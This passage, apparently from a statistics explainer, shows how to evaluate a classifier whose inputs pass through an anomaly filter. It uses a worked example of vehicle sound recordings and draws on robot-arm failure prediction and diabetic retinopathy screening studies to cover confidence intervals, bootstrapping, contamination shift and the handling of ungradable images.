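The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s right answers out of n, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Right answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
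|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

For C's 1,250 flagged recordings, the usual and Wilson intervals agree to within a tenth of a point, so using Wilson throughout does no harm.

Both replacements still assume independent inputs. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, the clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group worked at every size. But if all 20 flagged recordings come from one bad afternoon, the depot has in effect a single observation of how C handles the fault, and it can't use any formula to predict how C would do the next afternoon.

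### A bootstrap that resets the threshold

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. A filtered test set meets that condition, since the recordings may be grouped and the threshold is itself an estimate. The evaluator can cover both at once:

1. Store each recording's anomaly score and whether each classifier was right on it.
2. Draw calibration recordings at random with replacement, as many as there were, and set a new threshold from them. If they are grouped, draw whole groups.
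3. Draw groups of test recordings, such as days, in the same way, keeping every recording from each chosen day.
4. Split the new test set at the new threshold, and compute the accuracies and differences of interest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The standard deviation of each result is its standard error.

Resampling repeats only the arithmetic, so it takes seconds. All classifiers are scored on the same draws, which keeps the comparison paired. Drawing whole groups is standard for this kind of data. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) puts several paraphrases of each question to a model and resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

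The procedure fails if there are only a few groups or if the calibration set is barely large enough. With 20 calibration recordings and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the highest score. No resample can contain a higher score, and 64% of resamples include the highest-scoring recording and so give the same threshold. In that case, the Beta distribution of the realised false-alarm rate is a better guide to threshold error. To include variation from the training data, the evaluator also has to retrain the classifiers, and to include variation from the reference data, the evaluator has to rebuild the detector.

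### Bias from an imperfect split

C's 95% interval on the nominal subset, 90.6% to 91.8%, excludes its 92% accuracy on good recordings. This is because the crackling recordings that the detector missed lower the accuracy by 0.8 points in every batch, not because of a fault in the sampling. With 100,000 recordings, the interval would narrow to 91.0–91.3%, and 92% would be more standard errors away from it.

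No standard error accounts for this bias or for the bias from flagging good recordings that are hard to classify. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because both biases recur in every resample. Messing makes the same distinction for language-model graders: analysing the variance shows how consistent they are, but checking whether they are correct requires outside ground truth.

With 2.3% of the nominal subset corrupted, the worst-case bounds on C's accuracy on the subset's clean recordings are 90.9% and 93.3%, before accounting for sampling error. Each bound has a standard error of SE(N)/(1 − ε), which is 0.31 points here. Extending the range by 1.96 standard errors on each side gives 90.3% to 93.9%, which contains the true accuracy of 92%.

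## Reporting the results and deciding where they apply

One table can hold most of what a reader needs. This one covers classifier C on the depot's 10,000 recordings, in the first version of the example, where the filter's choices are unrelated to difficulty. It assumes that the clerk's audit happened to give the true values.

| | Nominal subset | Flagged subset | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 8,750 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
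| Share of the whole set | 87.5% | 12.5% (r) | 100% |
| C's accuracy ± standard error | 91.2 ± 0.3% | 68.3 ± 1.3% | 88.3 ± 0.3% |
| Cars / trucks | 5,400 / 3,350 | 600 / 650 | 6,000 / 4,000 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the larger class | 61.7% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Corrupted share, from the audit | 2.3% | 64% | 10% |

Readers also need some facts about the filter:

- the detector and its reference data
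- the target false-alarm rate (5%) and the number of calibration recordings (200), which together put the realised rate between about 2.7% and 7.7%
- the audited false-alarm rate, 5% (95% interval 4.2–5.8%), and detection rate, 80% (66–91%), from 300 inspected recordings in each subset
- what the standard errors cover, which here is only the sampling of independent test recordings (allowing for error in the threshold would raise the flagged subset's from 1.3 to about 2.9 points)

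A second table gives the results at other thresholds. Because the evaluator has kept every recording's anomaly score, the detection rates at those thresholds can be calculated from the same audit.

| α | d | r | Nominal subset | Flagged subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5.9% | 90.0 ± 0.3% | 60.6 ± 2.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 91.2 ± 0.3% | 68.3 ± 1.3% |
| 10% | 88% | 17.8% | 91.5 ± 0.3% | 73.7 ± 1.0% |

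Accuracy rises in both subsets as the filter gets stricter, although C is right on 88.3% of the whole set throughout. Going from 5% to 10% moves 530 recordings out of the nominal subset. This raises both averages because C is right on 86.4% of those recordings, which is below its accuracy on the rest of the nominal subset and above its accuracy on the recordings already filtered out. An evaluator who published only the subset accuracies could make C look better on both by making the filter stricter.

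If the evaluator is comparing classifiers, the table also needs the paired difference in accuracy and its standard error. For example, C is 0.8 ± 0.2 points more accurate than its predecessor on the nominal subset.

### Which figure suits which decision

If the depot leaves the cable as it is and lets C label every vehicle, whole-set accuracy is the right figure to use, and the depot should expect 117 mistakes per thousand vehicles.

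If the depot puts the same detector in front of C, at the same threshold, it needs both the nominal-subset accuracy and r. Out of every thousand vehicles, C classifies 798 correctly and 77 incorrectly, and the other 125 are left unclassified. The 91.2% accuracy alone doesn't show how many vehicles are left unclassified, because a filter that rejected half of all vehicles could produce the same accuracy.

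If the depot has mended the cable, it needs C's accuracy on good recordings, which is 92%. Neither figure is exactly that, and accuracy on the nominal subset is only an estimate of it.

The choice between classifiers can depend on the same question, as it did for A and B at the depot and for the two leading methods on one footstep sensor.

### When the contamination share changes

All these figures assume that future recordings crackle as often as the test recordings did. Suppose the cable gets worse and π rises from 10% to 30%, with the same kind of crackle and the same detector. Then:

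- whole-set accuracy = 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 55% = 80.9%
- flagged share = 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%
- accuracy behind the filter = (0.7 × 0.95 × 92% + 0.3 × 0.20 × 55%) / 0.725 = 88.9%

The next table compares this with the original test set and with a mended cable.

| π | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy behind the filter | Flagged share | Mistakes per 1,000 vehicles, no filter | Mistakes per 1,000 vehicles, with filter |
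|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 5.0% | 80 | 76 |
| 10% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 12.5% | 117 | 77 |
| 30% | 80.9% | 88.9% | 27.5% | 191 | 80 |

With the filter, C makes almost the same number of mistakes per thousand vehicles at every contamination share. Its accuracy still falls as contamination rises, because it leaves more vehicles unanswered. A worse cable mainly increases the number of unanswered vehicles, which more than doubles between the second row and the third.

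This projection needs C's accuracy on good and crackling recordings separately, preferably from audited recordings. In the second version of the example, where the filter favours easy recordings, the estimates derived from the subset accuracies (93.8% and 39.2%) would give a whole-set accuracy of 77.4% at π = 30%, 3.5 points too low.

### When people handle the flagged inputs

If the clerk labels the vehicles that the filter flags, the accuracy of the whole system is

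(1 − r)·(accuracy on the nominal subset) + r·h

where h is the clerk's accuracy on flagged vehicles. Suppose the clerk looks out of the window and is right 98% of the time. The system then scores 92.0% at π = 10% and 91.4% at π = 30%. The drop is small because the clerk absorbs the extra crackle, but the workload grows from 125 vehicles per thousand to 275.

A clerk with time to check only 150 vehicles per thousand would have to leave the other 125 flagged vehicles to C. If the clerk chooses among the flagged vehicles at random, the system's accuracy at π = 30% is 86.6%. Forecasting r therefore matters as much here as forecasting accuracy.

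Handing flagged inputs to people adds r·(h − F) to whole-set accuracy, where r is the fraction of inputs flagged, and h and F are the people's and the classifier's accuracy on them. A clerk who works only from the crackling recording and gets 70% of the flagged vehicles right would raise the system's accuracy from 88.3% to only 88.5%. The depot has to measure h on flagged vehicles, since the clerk's accuracy on clean sound is a poor guide to it.

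The test should also match how C will be used. In *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) explain how the UK's National Screening Committee weighs evidence on software that grades eye photographs. They note that most studies test the software in isolation, whereas patients depend on the whole pathway, including the human graders. They also describe anchoring bias, in which graders who see the software's answer may lean towards it. A clerk who sees C's guess before looking out of the window could do the same.

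### Selective classifiers under shift

A selective classifier is one that may decline to answer, usually when its confidence is low. Its coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such systems with an ideal one that accepts every input it gets right before any that it gets wrong. For a classifier with whole-set accuracy W and coverage c, the ideal accuracy on accepted inputs is

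100% if c ≤ W, and W/c otherwise

C has a whole-set accuracy of 88.3% and the filter accepts 87.5% of recordings, so an ideal selection would contain no mistakes. The real figure is 91.2%, a gap of 8.8 points. At π = 30% the gap is 11.1 points. (The depot's filter looks for crackle and not for C's mistakes, so it was never going to come close to the ideal.)

Rabanser and Papernot measured how this gap changes when the test data differ from the training data. They used CIFAR-10-C, pooling all 15 corruption types at each severity level, and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, where the test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. They averaged results over five random seeds and plotted accuracy against coverage. As the shift grew stronger, the curve fell further below the ideal, and declining to answer no longer separated the easy inputs from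 the hard ones. They describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong".

In the CIFAR-10-C test, every image in a set was corrupted, whereas most recordings at the depot are still good, so the filter has good ones to keep. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a fault affects every input than to the depot's current conditions. They also concern confidence scores, and a separately built detector may not share those scores' weaknesses. The choice of score matters too. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that its new scores gave better trade-offs between error and coverage than existing ones.

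A related kind of system outputs a prediction set, a list of classes meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) set this probability to 80% using the original CIFAR-10 data, then tested ten classifiers on two other collections of images from the same ten classes. The sets included the right class only 66.2% of the time on one and 63.9% on the other, so the guarantee can fail even when nobody has added faults to the images. Calibrating on labelled images from each new collection brought the figures back to 80.1% and 79.4%.

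Meeting a target on average isn't enough either. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used a mixture much like the depot's, with 90% of tissue images from one hospital and 10% from another. Every method it compared met its 90% target on the whole mixture. In principle, a method could do that by including the right answer for 95% of the first hospital's images and only 45% of the second's. If the second hospital's share then rose to 30%, the average would fall to 80%.

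### Predicting failure from the flagged share

After deployment the depot has no labels, but it can still count flags. A study at Google DeepMind tested whether such counts can predict performance. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, worked with two control programs for a robot arm that picks up objects. Each succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. The researchers set an anomaly detector's threshold so that it flagged about 35% of ordinary camera images, matching the failure rate. For any new condition, they then predicted

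success rate = 1 − share of images flagged

They chose twelve conditions, including coloured lighting, a different table colour, a different table height and a person standing nearby. For each condition, they used an image editor to alter 100 ordinary images and ran the detector on the edited images. Then they tried each program on the real robot at least 20 times per condition, for more than 500 trials in all.

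| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |

The predictions were better at ranking conditions than at giving success rates. They correctly ranked a different table height, which cut the first program's success rate to about 10%, as much more harmful than a person nearby, which had little effect. Majumdar and colleagues write that the errors with edited images are roughly in the range of noise. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate would be off by about 9 points on average from chance alone. That could explain most of the 10-point error, but not the 19-point one. The real-image predictions were noisier because they used only about 20 images per condition.

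The same formula would underestimate accuracy at the depot. C is wrong on 8% of good recordings, so the threshold would have to flag 8% of them. If the detector then flagged 85% of the crackling recordings, the predicted accuracy would be 84.3% at π = 10% and 68.9% at π = 30%, against true values of 88.3% and 80.9%. The formula in effect counts every flagged recording as an error, but C is right on more than half of the crackling recordings. The robot study reduced this problem by measuring distances inside each control program, which ties the detector to what is unfamiliar to that program.

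The depot can improve on this by using the rates from its audit. If r climbs from 12.5% to 27.5%, those rates imply a contamination share of 30%, and the projection above gives a whole-set accuracy of 80.9%. However, a wet autumn could raise the flagged share just as much by causing more false alarms. With π still at 10%, a false-alarm rate of 21.7% also produces r = 27.5%, and C's accuracy would stay at 88.3% if wet roads don't confuse it. A jump in r is therefore a reason to inspect some recordings before drawing conclusions about accuracy.

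A steady r doesn't prove safety. Majumdar and colleagues note that their method can't detect changes that leave the camera image the same, such as replacing an object with a heavier one that looks identical.

### Eye photographs too poor to grade

The same choice between two accuracies arises in medical screening, where the stakes are higher. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and screening programmes photograph the back of the eye to find it early. Some photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. Studies of screening software often leave these out, so their headline figures are nominal-subset accuracies.

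Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, report results both ways. Staff at ten Danish general practices photographed patients' eyes, and software graded the images. An eye clinic later photographed the same eyes through dilated pupils, and two specialists graded those photographs. This gave the researchers a reference answer even for the poor images. Two quality controllers judged 62 of the 336 images ungradable. Subtracting the published counts for gradable images from those for all images gives the results on the excluded ones:

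| | Gradable images | Excluded images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 242 of 274 (88.3%) | 58 of 62 (93.5%) | 300 of 336 (89.3%) |
| Disease found (sensitivity) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 2 of 4 (50.0%) | 14 of 19 (73.7%) |
| Healthy eyes cleared (specificity) | 230 of 259 (88.8%) | 56 of 58 (96.6%) | 286 of 317 (90.2%) |

The software was more accurate overall on the images that people couldn't grade than on the ones they could. It counts red spots on the retina, and a poor photograph probably shows fewer of them, so it called nearly all of these eyes healthy. Because 58 of the 62 eyes were healthy, answering "healthy" every time would also have been right on 58. But the software missed two of the four diseased eyes. Four cases are far too few to establish a rate, and even the sensitivity on all images has a 95% interval from 51% to 88%. Still, the example shows why a report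 needs the class mix of each subset, and why a screening study needs accuracy on each class as well as overall.

Leaving out unusable results can greatly change a test's apparent quality. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, combined studies of CT scans for heart disease. When they included scans that nobody could evaluate, the area under the curve fell from 0.99 to 0.93. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a positive result is in a sick person than in a healthy one, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

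### A repeat image or a referral

The argument for excluding poor images is that a clinic can retake them. A photograph of a blinking eye isn't a fair test of grading software if the nurse would have discarded it and tried again. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis, left ungradable images out of its pooled results on the grounds that they could make the assessment of the software inaccurate. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, was stricter and analysed only images in the best of three quality grades.

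Better technique makes many otherwise ungradable images usable. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, two doctors graded photographs from a hand-held camera, and every ungradable image counted as positive. The doctors' specificities were 70.4% and 76.2% without eye drops to widen the pupils and 89.2% and 91.5% with them, while sensitivity changed little.

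But somebody has to notice that an image is poor while the patient is still there. The software in the Danish study can flag images of insufficient quality but flagged none, and a few of the staff relied on it to check. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The software's quality check, treated as an anomaly detector, caught 8% of them, so accuracy on the images it accepted was nearly the same as accuracy on all of them.

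Software can also reject more images than people do. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that an algorithm found 20.9% of 4,537 patients' images ungradable, while expert graders found 13.1%. A paper that reports accuracy "on gradable images" therefore needs to state whether software or people decided which images were gradable.

The argument against excluding ungradable images is that every patient still needs a result, and a repeat photograph doesn't always provide one. In the Indian study, 21 of the 50 ungradable eyes had cataracts, which cloud the lens and would spoil the next photograph too. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. About one in seven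 of those with usable images at that screening therefore had retinopathy, though it may have developed since the first screening. The figures don't show how many people would have had a usable image if staff had tried again the same day.

Excluded patients also differ from the rest. People with ungradable images in the Scottish study had a mean age of 72. The Danish study lost 20 of its 183 patients because none of their images was good enough. Rabanser and Papernot warn that systems that withhold predictions may do so more often for some groups. They recommend reporting results separately for each group and documenting a plan for the cases that get no prediction.

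Screening programmes usually have a plan for images that can't be graded, and an evaluation can follow it. In England, patients with ungradable images get further tests or a hospital referral. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in London. It counted an unassessable image or a technical failure as a positive result, because a person would have to review it. The systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed referral. They also gave positive results for between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, so the work left for human graders varied widely. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, also set a rule in advance that any image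 the software couldn't grade would count as positive, because national guidelines call for referral in such cases.

### Counting inconclusive results

The Danish counts show how much depends on this choice. The table treats the 62 poor images in four ways:

| Treatment of the 62 poor images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Images sent to a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80.0% | 88.8% | 41 of 274 |
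| Use the software's answers | 73.7% | 90.2% | 45 of 336 |
| Count all as positive | 84.2% | 72.6% | 103 of 336 |
| Count all as wrong | 63.2% | 72.6% | – |

Counting the poor images as positive gives the highest sensitivity, because every diseased eye among them leads to a referral, but it also more than doubles the number of images specialists must review. This sensitivity applies to a clinic that can recognise poor images and refers those patients. The second row shows what happened in the Danish practices, where the software graded every image.

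The last row follows the "intention to diagnose" rule, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends to avoid overestimating a test. The rule is deliberately harsh: it counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Under this rule, C is right on 79.8% of the depot's vehicles when the filter is in place and nobody handles the flagged ones. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that nobody had checked the approach with simulations, and propose a statistical model for combining diagnostic studies instead.

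Authors who publish the counts don't have to choose one treatment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with three rows (positive, inconclusive and negative) and two columns (disease and no disease). For the Danish study, the disease column would be 12, 4 and 3, and the no-disease column would be 29, 58 and 230. Readers could use those six numbers to calculate the results under three of the four treatments. The second treatment also requires the software's answers on the poor images.

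*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a further distinction between valid and invalid inconclusive results. A valid one comes from a test that worked but gave no clear answer, and it goes in the six-number table. An invalid one, such as a failed photograph, goes in a separate table, also divided by whether the patient had the disease. At the depot, a clean recording of a van that sounds like both a car and a truck would be valid, and a recording obscured by crackle would be invalid. An anomaly detector can flag both, so separating them requires an audit.

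The current reporting standard for medical AI, which more than 240 people helped draw up, covers much of this (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* calls for an explanation of how indeterminate results and missing data were handled, separate lists of exclusions for participants and for data in the order they were applied, a diagram of how participants moved through the study, and a table of test results against the reference answers. Authors can choose how to treat indeterminate results, so two studies can both comply and still publish headline accuracies that aren't comparable.
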